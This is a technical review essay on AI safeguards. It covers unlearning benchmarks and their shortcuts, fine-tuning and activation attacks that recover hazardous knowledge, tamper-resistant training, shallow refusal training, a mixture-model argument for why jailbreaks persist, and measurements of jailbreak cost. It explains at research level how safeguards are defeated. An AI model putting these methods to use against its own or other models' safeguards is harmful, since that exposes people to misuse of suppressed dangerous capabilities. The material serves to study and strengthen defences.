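Thaker and colleagues tested whether unlearned models react to a subject's vocabulary. They took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the biology forget set. The original model generally did slightly better on the altered questions. The model edited with RMU lost 28% in accuracy across MMLU and ended up close to guessing. With latent adversarial training added, it did worse than guessing in every category they examined.

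The published MMLU scores don't reflect this because the forget and retain questions hardly overlap. A method can do well by detecting which kind of question it is given, but real requests often mix the two. Thaker and colleagues combined two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model trained to decline questions about the forgotten authors refused to answer either. Another method, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, allowed both. Gradient ascent handled the pairs better, but its answers were worse to begin with.

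Some solutions exploit the format even more crudely. Nearly every TOFU question or answer contains the author's full name, so Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches for the forgotten names and returns a refusal whenever it finds one. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forget set and changed none of the retained answers. On WMDP, the classifier-based method had learned to rely on a header that the testing software adds to each question, in which the word "college" marks harmless questions. Without the header, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

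Thaker and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on half the WMDP questions. Used as a filter, it lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to 32% on the remaining questions, about the same as RMU, and lowered virology scores less. But when they trained it on the documents that WMDP supplies for unlearning, it could not distinguish hazardous test questions from harmless ones. A filter that works only on exam questions can therefore score as well on WMDP as a method that edits the model.

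Changing the wording has a similar effect. Sasaki and colleagues gave four small models medical training and applied gradient ascent to 40,000 harmful examples. Direct harmful questions then succeeded 0% of the time, but the same kinds of question in unfamiliar jailbreak wording succeeded 21 to 42% of the time. With medical training alone, the jailbreaks succeeded 39 to 60% of the time, so the unlearning helped, but much less than one would expect from the 0% result. Their method of making a model forget everything outside medicine held jailbreak success to 0.3% or less when combined with software that replaces near-random output with a refusal.

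#### Synthetic facts

Models learn TOFU's facts in a short fine-tuning run after pretraining, which gives researchers a clean comparison model but also makes the facts unusually easy to forget. The model learns them last, from a small dataset with known boundaries, in much the same wording as the test. A model's knowledge of smallpox, by contrast, comes from many documents written for different purposes and is connected to much of its other knowledge of biology.

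Facts that a model learns late in training may also be easier to remove. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities. A method could do well on TOFU by removing this wrapper, and the same edit might barely affect knowledge from pretraining. The experiments with different training orders described earlier also suggest that when a model learns something affects what unlearning does to it. These are good reasons to expect TOFU to overstate how well unlearning methods work, but they don't establish by how much.

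Maini and colleagues designed the benchmark for private individuals who appear on a single web page and want to be forgotten. They doubt that it makes sense for a model to forget a former president, who appears everywhere. Hazardous biology is closer to the second case because it is also covered in many sources. WMDP avoids this difficulty by testing knowledge from pretraining, but there is usually no model retrained without that knowledge to compare with.

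#### Facts and skills

According to Li and colleagues, a low WMDP score means a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but a high score doesn't mean it is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The first claim assumes that the model's answers reflect its knowledge, which the cases above put in doubt. It also assumes that factual knowledge is what limits a model's ability to help with misuse. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge related to biological risk and doesn't measure the capability itself, which may depend on interpreting images or using tools. WMDP-Cyber includes some questions that require reasoning about code, but choosing among four answers is very different from finding a flaw in a real program.

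### Repairs

Li and colleagues warned from the start that testing on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found several that tested only on WMDP. WMDP and TOFU together appeared in 31% of the papers, so flaws in these benchmarks affect much of the field.

O'Brien and colleagues have since made two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. Their unfiltered model scored 53% on the full set but 43% on this one, and the filtered models scored 34 to 35%. The second version has 1,076 questions and doesn't show the model the options. They measure how probable the model finds each answer on its own, adjusted for length, so the model can't compare answers or benefit from choosing the longest.

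The choice of benchmark version can change which safeguard looks better. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtered pretraining on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored low just because they were bad at multiple-choice tests. Extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised their scores by only about two points, which suggests that the models lacked the knowledge being tested.

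Other fixes address the gap between forget and retain questions. Thaker and colleagues released their paired and altered questions, and recommend benchmarks that don't reward fitting a method to the test. Zhang and colleagues now report results on prompts that mix forget and retain requests. On these prompts, their method beat the alternatives but scored only 0.44 and 0.47 out of 1 on the two larger TOFU splits.

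## What fine-tuning brings back

Researchers usually check whether unlearning has removed a capability by briefly fine-tuning the edited model and testing it again. In most experiments the model's test score recovers, sometimes after training on text that doesn't contain the missing knowledge.

### A thin layer over intact abilities

One explanation is that fine-tuning adds a thin layer, the wrapper mentioned earlier, over a model's existing abilities. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models whose abilities they could control. One model learned in pretraining to count how often letters such as "a" appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings in which "b" tended to appear exactly once more than "a". The model seems to have found the right answer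 by counting the a's and adding one. Its accuracy at counting a's improved again after they deleted just 5 to 15 of the network's units.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models that write short English stories to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. They gave the same retraining to a comparison model that had seen no twists in pretraining. One edited model and the comparison model each started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 updates, the edited model had reached 56% and the comparison model 31%. The comparison model was still at 44% after 300 updates, so the relearning cost ratio for reaching 56% was below 0.1. The figures are noisy (another edited model fell from 88% at 30 updates to 50% at 300), so they are stronger evidence that a head start exists than of how large it is.

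Fine-tuning tends to add a wrapper around a model's underlying computation without changing it, but this isn't always so. Fine-tuning generally uses much smaller updates than pretraining, and in some of the toy models, larger updates altered the underlying computation.

### Recovery after unlearning

Unlearning methods are supposed to change a model more deeply than ordinary fine-tuning does. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this on three edited versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the public RMU model, whose activations turn to noise on hazardous subjects. They made the second with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a relative of gradient ascent, and the third with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training refusals. They then trained low-rank adapters on ten examples from the retain set,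 which doesn't overlap with the forget set.

| WMDP-Bio accuracy, per cent | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| After the edit | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| **Recovered share** | **0.92** | **0.66** | **0.80** |
| After altering activations, with no training | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

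Fine-tuning on the ten examples lowered the models' MMLU scores by less than two points, and a thousand examples fully restored all three. RMU was easier to undo than refusal training. NPO was the hardest to undo, but it had lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one for RMU.

Li and colleagues had earlier found that simple classifiers could barely read the right answers off an RMU model's activations, which suggested that the knowledge had been removed. Łucki and colleagues also found little to read in any layer, yet fine-tuning brought the answers back almost at once. The knowledge was still in the weights, even though the scrambled activations no longer carried it.

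Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran a broader comparison. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to recover its biology knowledge in eleven ways, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or activations. No fine-tuning run used more than 16 updates or 128 examples. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in per cent for some of the methods, with a separate score for the quality of the model's written answers.

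| Method | Before any attack | Best prompt-based attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.13 |
| TAR, a method designed to resist tampering | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking resisted prompts almost perfectly, but fine-tuning undid it. A single update on 64 examples restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some of these runs used biology papers from WMDP's own collections, so the models may have learned some new information, but they could learn little from one update.

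Che and colleagues recommend tampering for evaluating closed models too, even though outsiders can't reach their weights. Fine-tuning gives a more cautious estimate of what some future prompt might extract than a search over prompts does. They compare this to designing a building for several times its expected load. On 64 of their 65 model versions, fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt-based attack. The result held for 60 of the 65 when they repeated the comparison with an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the researchers building the defences hadn't seen. However, all of these versions derive from one Llama model. A cautious estimate can also overstate the danger of a closed model when its users can only send it prompts.

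### Why harmless training undoes a safeguard

Fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the hazard can restore hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning changes the weights to lower the loss on the new examples, and those examples usually contain nothing that penalises the model for losing a safeguard. If the safeguard is only a small change that leaves the knowledge in place, another small change can be enough to break it. Łucki and colleagues traced much of RMU's effect to 0.9% of the weights, and deleting those weights raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 54%.

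With RMU, there is probably also a more direct reason. RMU scrambles activations on hazardous biology, and the scrambling likely spills over into ordinary biology. This makes the model worse at predicting the next word of a biology paper, so training on such papers would tend to switch the scrambling off, including for virology.

Jain and colleagues warned in 2023 that people could accidentally remove a model's safeguards by training it for an unrelated task. When Sasaki and colleagues later trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on medical instructions, its rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 9% on one set of direct questions and from 5% to 19% on another. With jailbreak wording, the rate on the second set rose from 10% to 59%. The effect varies between models. A smaller Llama already gave harmful answers to about half of the jailbreaks, and medical training hardly changed that.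 In tests covering 21 open-weight models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found in *TamperBench* that harmless fine-tuning made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of general ability.

Fine-tuning can partly undo even drastic edits. Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned a model that they had made forget everything outside one chosen field, using 400 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. Attack success rose from close to zero to about 40%. They concluded that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them, and they recommend it only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards.

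These percentages measure a model's propensity to comply. A model that has stopped refusing may still give useless answers, so the results are good evidence that safeguards are fragile but weaker evidence that detailed knowledge survived.

### Facts that nobody taught again

Deeb and Roger designed their test to detect knowledge that survives unlearning. One of their datasets covers the years of major twentieth-century events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all the dates, retrained it on four-fifths of them (628 questions) and tested it on the other 157. Learning the year of a treaty doesn't help the model work out the year of an earthquake, so a correct answer about the earthquake must come from knowledge that was in the weights before retraining.

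Retraining a model on some of the facts it has unlearned can bring back the others too, because unlearning tends to hide them all in the same way. When a model that has unlearned a set of dates is retrained on some of them, it loses a general habit of getting dates wrong, so it also recovers the other dates.

Deeb and Roger tried unlearning with RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. They used three sets of facts from pretraining: the dates, general knowledge from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Whenever unlearning had left other abilities mostly intact, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This measure includes lucky guesses, so if the original model scored 70%, a recovery of 88% would mean regaining about four-fifths of its margin over guessing. Even stronger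 RMU settings, which cut accuracy on retained material to 25%, left most of the dates recoverable.

Two further experiments checked the test. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and applied the retraining to a model that had never seen them. Its accuracy on the birthdays left out of the retraining was at most 31%, not far above guessing, so the retraining did not reveal the answers.

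The second experiment used a model that certainly still held the facts. Deeb and Roger taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. This was a demanding case because they had also trained the model to keep other people's birthdays, which should have forced it to suppress facts person by person.

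### Retained or relearned?

Edited models recover quickly, and they recover facts that the new training didn't contain. This suggests that the edits only suppress knowledge and leave it in the weights. But a capable model may recover quickly simply because it learns fast.

Speed alone can't answer this objection. A model that knows plenty of biology will learn virology faster than one that knows none, even if no trace of virology remains. Some recovery experiments also clearly teach new material. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) retrained edited models on the forget set itself, and two of them ended at 84% on it, above the original model's 79%. Evidence from speed therefore needs a comparison with a model that lacks only the ability in question. The plot-twist experiment and the Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues described earlier both include one. In both,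 the model that once had the ability regained it much faster than the comparison model learned it, but these were small models with artificial gaps.

The premise about untaught facts is stronger, but the high recovery rates that support it come from facts that weren't proven to be independent of one another. The model learned these facts in pretraining, and no comparison model without the knowledge exists, so the argument rests on a judgement that one fact doesn't give away another. Deeb and Roger could prove independence only for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. The recovery rate for those birthdays was below 35% with two of the three unlearning methods, so these methods may have removed the facts.

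That judgement is easy to accept for dates but harder to accept for WMDP, which has known shortcuts. Retraining on some of the questions might teach a model to pick the longest answer and so raise its score on the others. This effect is probably small, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models gained little from extra practice on multiple-choice questions. The RMU model's 61.6% after ten examples is also higher than any score models achieved from the answer options alone. NPO's 52.7% is not, so it is less convincing by itself.

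The last row of the first table above is the best reply to the objection, because the model learned nothing in that test. Łucki and colleagues left the RMU model's weights alone and changed its activations as it ran, and its accuracy returned to the original level. They made the same change for every question, so it couldn't have supplied the individual answers. This nearly settles the matter for RMU. The other two models recovered only part of their accuracy this way, so the case for them depends more on the fine-tuning results.

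### Edits that did not reverse

Xu and colleagues looked for unlearning that lasts. They tried to restore the forgotten material by training on no more examples than the forget set contained, then sorted the unlearning edits by whether the material came back and whether the model had kept its other capabilities.

Much of the lasting forgetting they found came from wrecking the model. In one series, they ran 100 rounds of gradient ascent on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, using scientific abstracts and computer code. With small updates, accuracy fell from 79% to 9% on the forget set and from 66% to 6% on the retain set, but retraining on the forget set brought both scores back to about their original levels. With updates six times as large, both scores fell to zero, and retraining raised each by only about two points.

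Both models scored poorly after unlearning, so their scores were little help in predicting which would recover. Xu and colleagues found a better indicator in how far each model's activations had moved from those of the original model. The ruined model's activations had moved more than ten times as far as the other's.

One method came closer to removing the target and sparing the rest by changing only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 79% to 28%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 32%. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and they saw the same pattern in two other models. The method holds up better than RMU, which can withstand little unrelated training. But the retraining left out the forget set, and in their main experiments, training on a tenth of it was enough to restore performance. The edit also lowered the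 model's score by 14 points on material it was meant to keep.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers accept that some knowledge will stay in the weights and try to make it hard to bring out. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best-known method, tampering attack resistance (TAR). It starts from a model that has already had ordinary unlearning. In each training round, the software simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, then measures how well the attacked copy handles the forbidden subject. It adjusts the weights of the model itself so that the same attack would achieve less next time. The training minimises

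λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. L_TR is low when the attack has failed, L_retain is low when the model still works normally on harmless text, and the two λ values set the balance between them.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to resist only the first few steps of the attack. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, which made the attacked copy spread its predictions over many possible tokens. After enough rounds of training, this effect lasted throughout the simulated attack.

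Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. Average accuracy on WMDP-Bio after an attack was 35% for TAR and 65% for RMU, compared with 71% for the unprotected model. TAR's accuracy also stayed close to chance on the chemical and cyber questions. No earlier method had come near this, and many researchers had doubted that it was possible. However, TAR reduced general knowledge by about 11 points, and they reported that some attacks using small adapters or unfamiliar training settings still worked.

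Later tests have been less encouraging. TAR resisted most of Che and colleagues' nine fine-tuning attacks, only one of which raised its WMDP-Bio score by more than ten points. But the model struggled to write fluently, so they considered its robustness unremarkable. A model trained with RepNoise, another method designed to resist fine-tuning, stayed fluent, but its score rose from 29% to 65% under attack. Che and colleagues cite concurrent work by Qi and colleagues as further evidence that such defences are easy to undo.

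TAR can also protect refusals, but it was less successful at this even in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests, where harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time after tampering, compared with 73% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Hossain and colleagues subjected refusals to a much harder test in 2026. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model and counted only attacks that left general ability mostly intact. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The highest score for TAR was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the same model without it, but TAR had cut accuracy on a general test from 45% to 18% before any attack. Larger models were no safer, with Llama-3-70B reaching 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples.

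Some newer defences help against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful. A defence called Booster, with carefully tuned settings, then lowered one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, though another model still scored 0.41. This could be useful to a company whose customers fine-tune a model on mostly harmless data. At full strength, the attack defeated every version of the defences they tuned this way. SEAM, a more recent method, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports weaknesses in both SEAM and TAR.

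Part of the disagreement comes from who does the testing. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best resist several hundred steps. Filtering the pretraining data has produced more durable results, but a developer has to do it before training the model.

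## What jailbreaks show about refusal training

Most people can only send text to a closed model, so in practice its refusals matter more than its resistance to fine-tuning. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

### What success and failure prove

If a jailbreak gets a correct and detailed answer from a model, and the prompt didn't supply the missing knowledge, this shows that the model already had the capability and refusal training had only suppressed it. A jailbreak is cleaner evidence of this than a fine-tuning result, because fine-tuning could have taught the model the answer.

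A jailbroken model's answers also have to be right, but many tests only measure whether the model cooperates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares jailbroken systems with similarly capable models that have no safeguards. The Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave prohibited information almost as accurately as the unprotected models did, so their safeguards had left the ability largely intact.

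A failed jailbreak doesn't show that the ability is gone. A filter outside the model may have blocked the answer, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. In tests by Che and colleagues, for example, circuit breaking withstood nearly every prompt, but brief fine-tuning defeated it.

### Refusals a few words deep

Jailbreaks worked so well on older models partly because refusal training had changed little more than the start of their answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested small Llama and Gemma models on 330 harmful instructions. The refusal-trained Llama began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. They then took the base versions, which had no refusal training, and started their replies with the opening words of a refusal.

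| Harmful answers, per cent | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no opening supplied | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| Base model, "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| Base model, "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| Base model, "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Refusal-trained model, no opening supplied | 0 | 2.1 |

When their replies began with the longest refusal opening, the base models were about as safe as the trained ones. They had learned from ordinary text that people who decline a request rarely go on to fulfill it. Refusal training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first few words of its replies.

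To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues went through a set of harmful answers token by token and measured how far the trained model's predictions differed from the base model's:

Dₖ = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the trained and base models give to v as the k-th token, given the request and the answer so far. Dₖ is zero when p and q are identical. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller for later ones. The trained models almost never began a harmful answer themselves, but when one was already under way, they went on to produce harmful text more than half the time.

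This also helps explain why so little fine-tuning is needed to undo refusals. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The updates changed its predictions most at the start of the answer, where most of the safeguard was.

Models learn this shortcut because nothing in training discourages it. People who write sample answers for a model to copy don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. When developers reward a model for its own outputs, nearly all of its answers to harmful requests soon begin with a refusal, so it is rarely penalised for how it would continue a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues added examples that open with harmful text and then turn back to a refusal, which often made the model more robust to common attacks.

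### What training has changed since

Those were small models from 2023 and 2024. Many newer models reason at length in writing before they reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this lets them apply specific safety policies to a request, so refusal no longer has to depend on the first words of the answer.

Other work suggests that a model's activations still distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones well after the model has stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted the marker that normally opens a model's turn into the middle of an answer. A simple classifier could identify harmful answers from the activations at that marker, and the difference grew clearer as the answers got longer. Activations at the answer's ordinary words were much less informative. The model wasn't using this signal to stop, but a developer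 could build a safeguard that does.

*ShallowDefend*, a defence paper from October 2026, still describes safety training in current models as shallow. Its remedy also targets the start of the response, but replaces the stock apology with an assessment of the request that ends in an explicit decision about how to respond. Training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and has little effect on the text that follows. An attacker then has to corrupt the model's judgement of the request, which should be harder than getting it to avoid a few set phrases.

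### The mixture argument

If shallow refusals were the whole problem, better training might solve it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that jailbreaks would remain possible as long as training makes bad behaviour rare without eliminating it. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₊ is the well-behaved component, P₋ is the ill-behaved one, and α is the share of P₋ before any prompt. This mixture resembles the training text, which comes from many sources, some polite and some abusive. Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. A well-aligned model has an average score close to +1, so its α is small.

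A prompt changes the shares, because some prompts are more typical of one component than the other. By Bayes' rule, the ill-behaved share after a prompt s is

α(s) = α P₋(s) / [α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)]

Suppose α starts at 0.001 and each sentence of the prompt is three times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. Each sentence then triples the odds of the ill-behaved component.

| Sentences in the prompt (invented example) | Odds multiplied by | Ill-behaved share |
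|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 81 | 7.5% |
| 6 | 729 | 42% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 87% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 98% |

The share passes one half at the seventh sentence. Making bad behaviour rarer in the first place helps surprisingly little. If training cut α to one in a million, a thousand times smaller, an attacker would need 13 sentences instead of seven. The length needed to reach one half is roughly

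n ≈ ln[(1 − α)/α] / β

where β is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per sentence, here ln 3 or about 1.1. Shrinking α lengthens the prompt only logarithmically.

Wolf and colleagues prove that for any α above zero, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as P₋, provided the two components differ enough. Choosing the best of several outputs doesn't prevent this. Under some further assumptions, instructions to behave well at the start of the prompt don't prevent it either, and an attacker can spread the harmful prompt over a conversation.

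#### Testing the assumptions

The proof requires the components to stay distinguishable, which is a strong condition. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence must on average favour P₋ by more than some fixed β, regardless of how much text has come before. If each sentence in the example carried only half as much evidence as the one before (half the logarithm of the ratio), the odds could never grow more than ninefold, and the ill-behaved share would stay below 0.9% however long the prompt.

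Wolf and colleagues estimated β for models in the Llama family and built prompts that made real models misbehave, so the condition held well enough for those models. They also saw preliminary signs that training with human feedback makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish. Such training might lower α but raise β, cancelling some of the benefit.

Training could also lower β. Qi and colleagues added examples in which a refusal follows harmful text. Training on them raises the probability that the well-behaved component assigns to harmful text in the conversation, which makes that text weaker evidence for P₋. The mixture argument doesn't rule out this kind of progress, and it gives developers a reason to work on how a model responds to a hostile context as well as on how often it misbehaves in an ordinary one.

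The proof also places no limit on the length of the prompt, but a real model can process only so much text at once, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The limit makes no difference in the example above, which needs only seven sentences. It matters when the components are hard to tell apart. If each sentence were only 1% more likely under P₋, the prompt would need about 695 sentences, which many current models can still process. With a smaller difference or a much smaller α, the prompt might not fit.

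Even where both assumptions hold, the theorem covers only whether a model will comply with a request. A model that never learned virology could comply fully and still get the virology wrong. The theorem also doesn't cover filters outside the model or establish how much work it takes to find a suitable prompt.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

OpenAI accepts that any model built on deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make finding them slow and expensive. The best evidence of progress is therefore how much effort testers need to find one.

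The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Its experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. They found one for the older system in 10 minutes by using a publicly known weakness. The newer system took them more than seven hours and required a new technique, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. Two systems aren't enough to establish a steady trend, and biology is one of the best-defended subjects. The Institute often found it much easier to jailbreak the same systems on other subjects.

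More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Robustness depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into defences.

By July 2026, the cost of jailbreaking a model varied widely between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The cost was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only $24 for Grok in cybersecurity, its weakest subject. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if it exists, would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes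 little effort, and for some models, expert help multiplied the number of successful jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI warns that finding no jailbreak doesn't certify a model as secure. In June, for example, the US government had restricted Fable 5 over a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

Measurements like these don't isolate refusal training, because other safeguards may account for most of the result. GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company mainly strengthened the defences around the model for GPT-5.6, then worked on the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The OpenAI system card reports how often each model refused a fixed set of jailbreak prompts without those outer defences.

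| Jailbreak prompts refused by the model alone, per cent | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two systems most resistant to attack in FAR.AI's test, but it complied with most of OpenAI's biology prompts when tested without the protective software around it. Although the two tests used different attacks, the results suggest that much of Sol's resistance came from that software.

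Astra's improvement is partly a result of how OpenAI chose the prompts. Automated attackers had written them to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, and Astra also improved against unfamiliar attackers that adapted over several turns. This is reasonable evidence that its refusals generalise. Astra also doesn't seem to be refusing everything, since it did not refuse 97.8% of harmless biology requests, compared with 98.9% for Sol.

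High refusal rates offer less protection against someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, a model that refused 91.5% of them would have about a 49% chance of refusing eight in a row. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from each failure, and a model that resists one version of an attack may resist the rest. For this reason, OpenAI's multi-turn test counts a success only if the model withstands all of a given number of attempts.

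OpenAI also tested Astra with its outer defences in place. Four outside teams, which could see where the safeguards had blocked them, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's private reasoning, found new jailbreaks that produced help with software exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. One part of the automated testing took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

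None of this removed the underlying ability. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws when it ran with the settings for approved security specialists. Under its ordinary settings, the model refuses most attempts to get this kind of help.

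## Few-shot imitation and learning from the prompt

A jailbreak brings out knowledge that a model already has, but in-context learning also lets a user supply knowledge that the model lacks. So even if a developer has truly removed some dangerous knowledge, a user may be able to put it back for the length of a conversation.

### How a prompt sets a task

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested in-context learning in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. They ran it on more than two dozen datasets without fine-tuning it for any of them. The prompt contained an instruction alone (zero-shot), one worked example, or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). A few-shot prompt can be as simple as this invented one:

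```
sofa: furniture
trout: fish
oak: tree
violin:
```

A model will probably continue with "instrument". The prompt doesn't state the task, but text that opens with three such pairs usually completes the fourth. Pretraining rewards a model for detecting patterns like this because ordinary text is full of lists, tables and exercises that repeat them.

The three examples only showed the model what kind of answer to give and taught it nothing about violins. A prompt can also supply new content. Brown and colleagues made up the word "Gigamuru", told GPT-3 that it meant a type of Japanese musical instrument, and asked for a sentence using it. GPT-3 wrote about owning one that an uncle had given as a gift. The difference matters for safety because examples that only set the task reveal a capability the model already had, whereas supplied content can let it do something it otherwise couldn't. Greenblatt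 and colleagues made a similar distinction when they refused to count a translation ability that depended on a dictionary in the prompt.

It isn't always clear whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from its training, and Brown and colleagues left the question open. Examples still raised GPT-3's score on a trivia test from 64.3% to 71.2%, and the benefit often grew with the size of the model.

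Few-shot prompts can also weaken safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with 16 solved questions about hazardous biology in the prompt. Models pretrained on filtered data still scored lower than the model pretrained on unfiltered data, but circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, withstood the prompts better than filtering did. Models with both defences were robust to these prompts.

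### Why developers may have to keep the ability

The argument that developers cannot take in-context learning away has three premises:

1. Harmful and harmless requests rely on the same general ability to learn from the prompt.
2. A model without this ability would be a poor product.
3. As long as the model has it, anyone who supplies the missing content can get the dangerous output.

If all three are true, removing dangerous knowledge from the weights isn't enough, and the developer also has to control what people do with the prompt.

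*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how the shared ability works inside models. It studies attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information forward from earlier tokens. Some heads copy text one token at a time, which a model needs to repeat a nonsense string. Others copy whole words, and models rely on these for tasks such as translating a word. With the token-copying heads disabled, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The ability therefore doesn't depend on a single part that a developer could cut out. Neither kind of head seems to be tied to a particular subject, so disabling both would presumably damage harmless uses as much as harmful ones.

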